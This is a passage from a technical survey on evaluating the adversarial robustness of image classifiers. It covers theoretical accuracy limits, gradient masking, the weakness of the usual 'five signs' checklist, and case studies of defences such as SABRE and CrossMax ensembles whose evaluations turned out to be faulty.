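Robustness is also limited at smaller bounds. If two images x₁ and x₂ have different labels and are an l-infinity distance d apart, their average, m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, is a valid image within d/2 of both. A pixel that is 0.2 in one image and 0.6 in the other, for example, is 0.4 in the average, which is 0.2 from each. The classifier gives m a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two images, so they can't both be robust at d/2.

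Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive a limit on accuracy from this. A classifier can be robustly correct on at most one image in each such pair, so if 1,000 test images contain 120 pairs with no image in common, robust accuracy can't exceed 88%. For two equally large classes, they prove that choosing as many of these pairs as possible gives the exact limit. With ten classes, pairs alone can't bring the limit below 50%. The grey image gives a lower limit because images from all ten classes can be perturbed to it, and the classifier can give it only one label.

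The bound at which this matters depends on how close images of different classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, and that no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.27 between differently labelled images among 10,000 from CIFAR-10, so the first conflict occurs at half that distance, 0.135, or about 34/255. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured the smallest distance between training images for each pair of classes. These distances ranged from 0.211 to 0.412, so by a bound of about 53/255 every pair of classes contains images that can't both be robust.

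These distances are large compared with the standard bound. For the two CIFAR-10 classes that Bhagoji and colleagues tested, the limit on robust accuracy stays at 100% until ε is about 0.2, or 51/255. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images, and it kept 99.99% accuracy under attack at 0.031. That network is useless as a defence, but it shows that a network can represent such a classifier. High robust accuracy at 16/255 may be suspicious, but it is possible, so the check is conclusive only at much larger bounds.

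### What a failed check means

Suppose PGD leaves 30% robust accuracy at 128/255 on a balanced ten-class test set. At most 10% of the images can be robust at this bound, because every image can be changed into the same plain grey square, which the model assigns to a single class. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the images.

The attack at 8/255 normally uses the same code, loss and gradient as the attack at a very large bound. If the attack misses adversarial examples that must exist at the large bound, its failure to find any in a much smaller region is little evidence that none exist there. The accuracy measured at 8/255 is still a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but it is uninformative until the evaluator finds the fault, because the true figure could be anywhere below it.

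Failing this check is not evidence that the defence is weak, because a faulty attack can fail it against a sound defence or a worthless one. The fault may affect only large bounds. On one of the ballot classifiers, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed at 255/255 but did as well as the margin loss at every smaller bound. The scores at those smaller bounds needed no correction, but establishing this required running the attack with the margin loss too.

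### Finding the fault

The following order starts with the tests that take the least work.

1. Check the travel. No pixel value ever has to move by more than 1, so twenty steps of 13/255 are enough at any bound. If longer steps cure the failure, the score at 8/255 can stand, as long as the original steps covered that smaller range with room to spare.
2. Check the sign. After one very small step from the clean image, the loss should be higher for nearly every image. If it is usually lower, the code is descending when it should climb, or the model's gradient points backwards. Running the attack with the step reversed settles the matter.
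3. Count the zero gradients. If they come from an overconfident output, another loss will help. If they come from rounding or a similar operation, the attack needs BPDA. Gradients can also vanish or explode in a defence that cleans each image with a long optimisation loop. Athalye and colleagues get around this by searching over another variable, z, and setting x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attack can then skip the loop when it computes the gradient.
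4. Run the attack with and without BPDA on each component. It helps where a component has no usable gradient and does harm where it replaces a good one. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation to compute the model's output as well made some attacks far weaker and others useless. Approximate gradients also tend to need more steps.
5. Average over randomness. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the defence's random choices to one value. If the attack still fails, the fault lies elsewhere. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and average the gradient over more draws. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1, with a normal spread of 5 between draws. One draw has the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has it 98% of the time.

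### When noise causes the errors

An attack can also pass the check because of its random start alone. At 8/255, the noise in PGD's random start has a standard deviation of 4.6/255 and barely affects most classifiers. At 128/255, the standard deviation is 74/255 before clipping, and the starting image may already be unrecognisable. Robust accuracy then collapses even if the gradient is useless and PGD never improves on its starting point.

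The remedy is a noise-only control, in which the evaluator runs the same attack code with each gradient replaced by a random vector and leaves the bound, steps, restarts and method of selecting the best image unchanged. Classifying only the random starting images is quicker, but it tries fewer candidates per image than PGD does. The real attack should break clearly more images than the control. If both reach 100%, the comparison is uninformative, and the evaluator should lower the bound until the control fails on a good share of the images.

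Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, encountered this problem with a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classification. They trained another network to imitate the cleaning step and used its gradient for BPDA. They ran the test on about 100 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Bound | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
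| PGD with the imitation's gradient | 8/255 | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| PGD with the imitation's gradient | 64/255 | 63.8% | 12.0% |
| Random noise | 64/255 | 61.3% | 27.0% |

Noise alone accounts for about two thirds of the fall to 12%, so the fall is weaker evidence of a working attack than it appears, and at 8/255 the attack did nothing. Räber and colleagues conclude that the gradients carried no usable signal, which may be slightly too strong. With 100 images per run, the gap between 12% under the attack and 27% under noise is about 2.7 standard errors, so the gradient probably helped a little at the larger bound.

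### Models that answer at random

The grey-image limit also holds for randomised models. If a model gives the grey image the label y with probability p_y, its expected accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set whose images have all been turned grey is (p₁ + … + p₁₀)/10. This is 10% for every such model, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Attack success can stay below 100% even at ε = 1 if the model guesses at random. A model that ignores the image and guesses among ten classes keeps 10% accuracy at every bound. A model that guesses one time in five and otherwise uses an ordinary classifier has at least a 2% chance of giving the correct label, so no attack can bring its expected accuracy below 2%. An evaluator who expects exactly 100% success would wrongly suspect a fault.

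How errors are counted also matters more. Räber and colleagues attacked a weakened version of the diffusion defence at 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD with EOT on 64 images that the defence had classified correctly. In the second half of the run, it classified an average of 18 images correctly per step. It classified 14 correctly at the worst step, and only 9 were correct at every step. These counts give accuracies of 28%, 22% and 14% for the same attack.

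The last figure partly reflects randomness in the model's predictions. A model that classifies an unaltered image correctly in 98% of draws will get all of 100 draws right only 13% of the time. If any error counts as a success, an attack can therefore approach 100% success even if it leaves the image unchanged. The control is to classify the clean image as many times as the attack classifies its perturbed versions.

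### Models that may refuse to answer

Some defences can reject suspicious inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts such a model as robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbed version. A model that rejects everything is not robust under this definition, because it also rejects the clean image.

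Under this definition, the grey image and midpoint arguments both fail because the model can reject those images. But the attacker can still replace one test image with another. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, they can't both be robust at d, since the model must accept each one and give it its own label. The earlier limit applied at d/2, so the option to reject doubles the distance at which the limit applies.

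Tramèr proves that the factor holds in general. Suppose a model with rejection is robust on x at ε, and an attacker supplies an image within ε/2 of x. If the model accepts the image, the label is right. Otherwise, the defender searches within ε/2 of the supplied image for one that the model accepts. The search always succeeds, because x itself is such an image. Everything in the search region is within ε of x, so any accepted image there has the right label. The combined procedure is an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2, although the search would usually take far too long.

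The 10% limit therefore moves from ε = 0.5 to ε = 1. At ε = 1, true robust accuracy is zero for any model that correctly classifies clean images from at least two classes, because an attacker can replace any image with a clean image from a different class that the model accepts. The large-bound check should use ε = 1 for these models, and the attack must search for images that the model both accepts and misclassifies. If the application needs an answer for every input, rejections count as errors and the ordinary limits apply.

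The factor of two also helps to judge claims at smaller bounds. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2021, the best known figure at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. Their claims are therefore implausible, but not refuted, because the implied classifiers are too slow to build.

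### SABRE

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on a defence called SABRE. It filters noise out of each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras claimed that SABRE cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%. They also reported accuracy of about 92.66% at ε = 0.5, where no deterministic ten-class classifier can do much better than 10%.

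Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the 92.66% figure to faults in the evaluation. To show how visible the problem was, he gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and asked what looked wrong. Its answer listed that figure and the accuracy on a speech dataset, which rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. This rise is also impossible for a worst case, because the unaltered recording is always inside the bound.

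The cause was a needless use of BPDA. SABRE's filter was already differentiable, but the evaluation code replaced its gradient with the identity function's. Carlini edited one line to restore the real gradient. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy then fell below 5% with the original 7 steps and to zero with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it also fell to zero.

Diallo and Patras then changed the code three times, and each new version had a different fault.

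| Version | Fault | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Needless BPDA | Removed it | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Rounding with a backward gradient | Added BPDA | 21% attack success on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third | Rounding with zero gradient | Ignored the rounding during the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD steps raise accuracy | Reversed the steps | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

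The second version rounded pixel values with a function that was meant to have a useful gradient. But between jumps, the code computes ⌊x⌋ − cx, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down and c is a constant. The slope there is −c, so PGD stepped away from the adversarial examples. Carlini tested this version on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with the published code, because Diallo and Patras had not supplied a model.

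A defence that fails a check can still give some protection, as this version did on MNIST. The protection came from a new step in the code that rounded each pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 doesn't move them past 0.5, and rounding removes it. An earlier defence that only rounded pixels had held attack success to 13%, so adding SABRE weakened the protection.

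For the third version, Diallo and Patras released their own CIFAR-10 model. It appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack because rounding to eight levels had set every gradient to zero. The fourth version dropped the rounding, and the supplied PGD attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini does not explain why reversing the direction of the attack's steps worked. He adds that the designers gave him contradictory accounts of whether the original experiments included rounding.

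In their reply, Diallo and Patras call the limit at ε = 0.5 "theoretically sound" but say that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the perturbations. This is true, but if the attack missed perturbations that must exist, the 92.66% reflects the attack's failure and not the defence's strength. They attribute the higher accuracy under attack to the filter, which also removes noise from clean inputs. That might explain why a weak attack helps the classifier, but a competent attacker would leave the input unchanged rather than make it easier to classify.

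### A compression defence that stayed accurate

*Keep It Real* mainly studies a simpler kind of cleaning. Räber and colleagues compressed and decompressed each ImageNet image, using JPEG or one of several neural compression models, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Under 400 steps of PGD at 16/255, accuracy fell to near zero with most of these methods, but with a model called Hyperprior it was still 77.84%, compared with 79.20% without an attack.

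This is no violation of the limits proved above, since 16/255 is only an eighth of the bound at which the grey image becomes available. It was odd enough to investigate, though, and Räber and colleagues did so by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise. Accuracy was then 76.58%, so the real gradient was no better than a random one. Other attacks on the same defence, with a ResNet-50 classifier, confirmed the fault:

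| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the exact gradient | 78.84% | 78.72% | 76.94% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 27.16% | 6.99% |
| BPDA, compression treated as no change | 10.94% | 3.18% | 1.96% |
| BPDA with an imitation network | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Hyperprior had almost no robustness at any of these bounds. A defence that repeated JPEG compression 50 times had a similar weakness. At 8/255, PGD left 67.92% accuracy when it computed the gradient through all 50 rounds. Accuracy fell to 7.10% when PGD used the gradient of a single round, although the defence still applied all 50 during the test.

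### Does failure at large bounds vouch for small ones?

Räber and colleagues also argue that if a model fails at larger bounds, as some did at 16/255, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. They reason that changing ε affects only the size of the search space, not gradient masking.

The premise doesn't hold in general, because a loss surface can be flat close to the clean image and slope usefully further out. PGD would then work at 16/255 and fail at 4/255. On one of the ballot networks, by contrast, the attack worked better at 4/255 than at 16/255. *Keep It Real* suggests that masking also grows at 16/255 for CRDR, a compression model that can fill in realistic detail. Its evidence is that an attack using an imitation network's gradient left 7.98% accuracy at that bound, while one using the exact gradient left 13.93%. But the imitation attack had 100 steps and the exact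 one only 10. With 100 steps, the exact gradient left 2.54%.

A fall in accuracy at large bounds is still some evidence that the attack works, because it is more common when the attack does. To use invented figures, if 95% of sound evaluations and 60% of unsound ones show such a fall, an evaluator who began at even odds would end at 61% confidence that the evaluation was sound. For CRDR, comparing two attacks gives better evidence than the fall itself. At 16/255, the high-realism setting kept 52.70% accuracy against perturbations computed for the classifier alone but 13.93% under the exact gradient, so the exact gradient made the attack much stronger.

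Even then, the fall says nothing about how much robustness remains at the smaller bound. These are the results for high-realism CRDR on 5,000 images, which had a clean accuracy of 62.02%:

| PGD steps | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 1.30% |

With 10 steps, accuracy fell steeply between the two bounds, as expected from the argument. But the 36.10% measured at 4/255 was almost twice the accuracy after 400 steps, which was still falling.

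## Defences that pass the large-bound check and still fail

Running PGD for longer exposed most of the error in CRDR's score at 4/255. Against some other defences, PGD reaches 100% success at 255/255 and longer runs at 8/255 change the result little, yet the defences are still much less robust than their PGD scores suggest. The gradients PGD follows on these models are good enough for it to find adversarial examples within a large bound, but too poor for it to find them reliably within a small one.

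### A rough gradient is enough at a large bound

At ε = 1, any image that gets a wrong label is an adversarial example, so PGD can move far from the best direction and still find one. At ε = 8/255, there may be few adversarial examples, and reaching one may require changing most of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image in the right direction.

A linear classifier with weights of equal size shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack moves every pixel value by the full ε, but in the right direction for only a fraction p of them. Each wrong move cancels a right one, so the attack does as much damage as a perfect attack with a bound of (2p − 1) × ε. If p is 60%, that is a fifth of the stated bound (ignoring clipping):

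| Stated bound | Bound of an equally damaging perfect attack |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.6/255 |
| 64/255 | 12.8/255 |
| 255/255 | 51/255 |

If the same arithmetic held for the pixel-reweighted CIFAR-10 classifier, the poor attack would leave about 75% accuracy at 8/255. Accuracy measured with PGD is 43.65%, so the poor attack would overstate robustness by more than 30 points. The attack would still pass the check at 255/255, because a bound of 51/255 is enough to break nearly every image.

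### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

PGD can increase the margin loss by raising the highest wrong-class logit, z_max, or by lowering the correct-class logit, z_y. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe what happens when these two aims call for opposite changes to a pixel and the less useful one has the larger gradient. They illustrate it with a classifier that has one input and two classes. This example has the same structure, with invented values:

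| Change to the input | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class logit | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Wrong-class logit | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Margin loss | 0.5 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Starting from 0, PGD moves right, because the correct-class logit falls quickly in that direction. It stops at +2, where the loss is higher than at the start but still negative, so the classifier is still correct. The only adversarial example is at −2. An attack that only raised the wrong-class logit would have moved left and found it.

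Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients in four CIFAR-10 defences, all variants of adversarial training. Feature scattering generates training examples by disturbing the network's internal features instead of raising the loss on the label. Adversarial interpolation training and bilateral adversarial training alter both the images and the labels. Sensible adversarial training stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold.

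They tested all four for the five warning signs. The table gives success rates over all images, including those the models misclassified before the attack. The bound is 8/255 except in the third column. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from how the output changes under many small random perturbations.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | PGD at 255/255 | Transfer from another model | SPSA |
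|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 100% | 10.89% | 24.80% |
| Feature scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 100% | 11.11% | 28.20% |
| Bilateral | 28.90% | 39.05% | 100% | 9.23% | 36.00% |
| Sensible | 27.29% | 40.14% | 100% | 9.90% | 37.90% |

PGD beat the one-step attack and both black-box attacks, and its success rose to 100% at the largest bound. To check the remaining sign, Ma and colleagues tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed to break, and found no adversarial examples. By the usual reading of the signs, the evaluations of all four defences were sound.

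Then they attacked the same models with a method they call margin decomposition:

| Training method | No attack | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 90.73% | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 91.51% | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
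| Standard adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

The PGD attack here was reasonably careful, with 100 steps of 0.8/255 and five restarts. Under this attack, all four defences beat standard adversarial training by at least 15 points, but they trail it by 8 to 10 points under AutoAttack.

### How margin decomposition works

Each run has 100 steps, in two stages.

1. For the first 20 steps, the attack follows only one half of the margin loss. One run raises z_max and ignores the correct class. The next lowers z_y and ignores the other classes, and further runs alternate between the two.
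2. For the other 80 steps, the attack follows the full margin loss from wherever the first stage ended.

In both stages the step size starts at 2ε and decreases smoothly to zero. The first stage moves the image out of the region where one term is much larger than the other. The second is needed because raising a wrong class's logit does not help if the correct class's logit rises more.

Ma and colleagues plotted the interpolation-trained model's margin loss around one image. The loss was flat in the direction that lowers the correct class's logit, z_y, and rose steeply in the opposite direction. An attack on that image has to raise z_y to reach an adversarial example, and standard PGD would rarely raise it.

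Running PGD for longer was a poor substitute for margin decomposition. On 1,000 images, Ma and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps of 2/255 from each of 100 random starts, or 40,000 gradient computations per image. This left the feature-scattering model with 64.10% accuracy, compared with 68.64% under a 40-step attack and 42.16% under margin decomposition. The long attack left 70.70% on the interpolation-trained model and 56.00% on the model trained with sensible adversarial learning. For bilateral training it left 64.08%, more than the 60.95% under 40 steps, which may be a misprint. On three of the four models, a 40-step attack with momentum left higher accuracy than PGD without it.

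A restart changes where the attack begins but not how it chooses a direction. In the one-input example, the attack would have succeeded from a random start to the left of −1. With thousands of pixels, a random start is hardly ever on the right side for enough of them at once. If 100 independent starts all fail on an image, the share of starts that lead to an adversarial example is probably below 3%, and may be far lower.

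The targeted attacks in AutoAttack handle the imbalance better than restarts. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced the feature-scattering model's accuracy to 37.29%, lower than the untargeted version of margin decomposition did. FAB also helps, because it first finds an adversarial example at any distance and then moves it inside the bound. An evaluator who ran the full AutoAttack would therefore have found that all four defences fail, which PGD and the five signs would have missed.

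### Where the imbalance comes from

Three of the four defences use label smoothing, in which the training labels give the correct class less than 100% and share the rest among the other classes. This teaches the network to give all the wrong classes similar logits. Ma and colleagues suspected that it also shrinks the gradients of those logits, leaving z_y to dominate the loss. To test this, they trained the same network with and without label smoothing:

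| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the PGD score of the adversarially trained network by almost six points without making it more robust. A designer who added it to an otherwise sound defence could easily mistake the higher score for greater robustness.

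One of the passes in the five-sign test also depended on the weakness of the black-box attacks it used. Transfer from another model broke hardly any images beyond those that the defences already misclassified, so even a weak PGD attack could beat it. SPSA was stronger, but it used an ordinary loss. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage losses, its success rate rose to 40.30% on the interpolation-trained model, 45.60% on the feature-scattering model and 48.80% on the sensible one. These rates are 9 to 14 points higher than those of white-box PGD, so the warning sign would have appeared if the test had used this version of SPSA.

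### Noise that weakens the attack

Randomness can produce the same false reassurance. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) proposed adding random noise inside the network, both in training and in use. In the default version, each weight w becomes w + αη, where η is a fresh random number with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer. Adversarial training learns one α per layer. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255, a small network with this noise had 45.94% accuracy under 7 steps of PGD, compared with 39.14% for the same architecture with adversarial training alone.

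When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off for testing, accuracy under attack dropped to 31.45%, below that of a network that had never had noise. This suggested that the noise might be spoiling PGD's gradient instead of strengthening the network, but it didn't prove it, because switching off the noise also changes the model. Rakin and colleagues rejected this explanation on two grounds.

Their first argument was that the defence passed the checks for all five signs. For example, PGD with a very large bound reduced accuracy to 0%. They reported no random sampling for the sign that involves it. They argued that sampling matters only if gradient attacks can't find adversarial examples, and that PGD found them once the bound was large enough. But the sign concerns images that PGD fails to break at the claimed bound, so success at a larger bound doesn't show that the sign is absent.

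Their second argument was that accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed level up to 100. They reasoned that if noisy gradients explained the defence's success, enough steps should eventually break it. That would be true if errors averaged out over a run, but PGD with a fixed step size keeps making new ones. Suppose a pixel's gradient has the right sign in 58% of draws, the bound is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. The pixel value drifts towards the damaging edge, but 42% of its steps go the other way. Its long-run average position is only about 3.8/255 from the clean value, and further steps do not improve on this, so the loss levels off with the attack at roughly half strength.

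Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested the defence with EOT. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them using 10 steps of PGD and five restarts. For EOT they used 25 draws of the noise at each step. These are the results at 4/255, with noise on the weights and one α per layer:

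| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Adversarial training with noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under plain PGD, the noise appears to add 9.7 points of robust accuracy. Once the attack averages the noise out, the noisy network is 6.4 points worse than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues trained, which covered two architectures, two bounds and several ways of adding the noise. For the vision transformers, five noise draws per attack step were enough to show the reversal.

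This counterexample to the five signs has a gap, because one set of networks passed the tests and a different set failed under EOT. Popovic and colleagues relied on the original CIFAR-10 results for the claim that the defence passes, and did not repeat all five tests on their ImageNet networks. The gap is probably harmless, since the method is the same and PGD also beat FGSM on ImageNet. Imbalanced gradients are a stronger counterexample, because Ma and colleagues checked for the signs and ran the better attack on the same four models.

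### A defence with recognisable attacks

An attack with a very large bound on an ordinary classifier usually produces what looks like coloured noise. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence for which the result looks like the target class. Starting from a uniform grey image, 400 steps of gradient descent towards a chosen CIFAR-100 label produced a recognisable picture of that object. With a bound of 128/255, an attack from "pear" to "apple" added an edge that divided the pear into two apples.

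The defence processes an image in three steps.

1. It makes copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them into one input.
2. Small linear classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each give their own class scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact.
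3. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that no single layer can decide the outcome.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer now gives it. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each class, such as the median or the third highest. In this invented example, an attack has fooled only the third layer:

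| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Mean score | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Layer 1 after subtraction | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 after subtraction | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 3 after subtraction | −20 | 0 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −2 |

Averaging the layers' scores would label the image a car, because one extreme score outweighs the rest, whereas CrossMax takes the median and labels it a dog. But taking the median also makes the gradient less useful, because the median depends on one layer's score at a time, and that layer can change as the attack proceeds. The gradient therefore gives PGD little information about the other layers that the attack also has to fool.

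Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure would have beaten the best model on RobustBench by about five points. They also proposed that models tend to be robust if their adversarial examples look meaningful to people.

### The accuracy falls to 11%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking at the standard bound. The loss surface they plotted around an image was covered in spikes. Fixing the random choices removed most of the spikes, but a local minimum remained that could still trap an attack. The original evaluation also passed only 60% of a unit test for weak attacks. The recognisable images had been a reasonable ground for optimism, because they suggested that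 gradient descent worked on the defence, at least at large bounds, and many robust models produce such images too.

The largest models in the original paper weren't public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own with the released code. They built the attack in stages, each keeping the earlier changes. The accuracies come from the corrected version of their paper because a bug in the first version had let perturbations exceed the bound.

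| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, a different loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because the randomness affected it less over 500 steps. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from replacing CrossMax with a simple mean while computing the perturbations, then testing them on the complete defence. Their success against it suggests that CrossMax was not the source of real robustness. The last stage of tuning, which averaged over up to 100 draws per step and used a hinge loss (a form of the margin loss), lowered accuracy by another 16 points.

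The adapted Auto-PGD spent the first 30% of its steps inside a bound of 3ε, the next 30% inside 2ε and the rest inside ε. This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 16.4% to 15.3%, which is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that starting with larger bounds helps against this defence.

All these figures come from 100 test images. An accuracy of 11% on 100 images has a 95% interval of about 6% to 19%, so the difference between 11.3% and 10.9% is not meaningful, but the fall from 61.8% is far too large to be chance.

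In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) disputes that the defence is as weak as the first attack made it appear. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, under his own attack at 8/255, for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of its network. A different model or a weaker attack could explain why this is higher than 13.6%. If the true figure is just over 20%, it is still less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

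Fort also argues that some successful attacks at 8/255 should not count as errors, because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images, both tiny, and the audience had few answers to choose from. Among the adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues published, some perturbations resemble the new class and others don't.

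Interpretable perturbations had misled people before. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also produced them and turned out to have little robustness under adaptive attack. To draw a recognisable apple within a bound of 128/255, an attack needs a gradient that gets broad shapes and colours right, but at 8/255 it may depend on fine detail that noise and CrossMax obscure.

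### Why passing the five signs proves so little

In all three cases PGD could raise the loss but followed a direction that was only partly right. In the first, one loss term outweighed another. In the second, random noise kept flipping the gradient's signs. In the third, the rule for combining layers kept most of them from contributing to the gradient. The attacks that succeeded followed a better direction, which longer runs and restarts had not found.

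The five signs can't detect this because each one compares PGD with a standard that a mediocre attack can meet: a single step, a black-box attack, random points, PGD at a smaller bound, or complete success with no bound. Random sampling is especially easy to beat. For the linear classifier with equal weights and 3,072 pixel values, the best of 100,000 random points would typically change the score less than 5% as much as the worst perturbation would.

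Athalye and colleagues presented the signs as symptoms of masking, and noted that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. Papers on new defences often treat the absence of the symptoms as if it met that requirement. Popovic and colleagues list eight that had done so by 2022. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) checks that accuracy falls to zero at large perturbations, among other tests, "to show that it does not rely on gradient obfuscation".

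Two papers from 2025 continue the habit. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* prints the list as a table with every item ticked and states that its defence passes every check. *MPD-SGR* runs the same five tests and concludes that there is no gradient obfuscation. Both treat the random-sampling sign much as Rakin and colleagues did, as relevant only if gradient attacks find no adversarial examples. Both concern spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses instead of continuous values. A pulse has no usable gradient, so PGD needs an approximate one. The five tests can show that the approximation helps the attack, but they can't rule out that a better approximation would change the score.

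*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) makes a better case because it shows that PGD reaches 100% success at large bounds and also includes longer runs, random starts and adaptive attacks. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to these checks for randomised defences, but they accept that even the longer list may miss some cases.

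A stronger attack can also show how much of a reported gain is real. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a module that rescales a network's internal signals, and they take the absence of three of the signs as evidence against obfuscation. They also report AutoAttack results. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the module's effect depends heavily on the attack:

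| Attack | Adversarial training | With the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.5 points |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.5 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.0 points |

Running PGD for five times as many steps did not change the gain, while AutoAttack reduced it by two thirds. The module may still help, but PGD misses far more adversarial examples with it than without it, and the three signs did not reveal this.

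## Other tests for a weak attack at the standard bound

At a very large bound, an evaluator knows that adversarial examples exist and can check whether PGD finds them. At 8/255, the evaluator normally does not know this, because a robust model may have no adversarial example there. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that alters the model so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example inside the bound. The paper compares this to a unit test, a small test with a known answer that programmers use to check one part of a program.

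### Planting an adversarial example

Their binarization test keeps the whole defence except the network's last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. It replaces that layer with one that has only two classes. For one CIFAR-10 image at a bound of 8/255, the steps are as follows.

1. Make 999 random copies of the image, changing each pixel value by up to 95% of the bound. These and the original form the "inner" class.
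2. Make one more copy in which every pixel value goes up or down by exactly 8/255, at random. This is the planted adversarial example, the only member of the "boundary" class.
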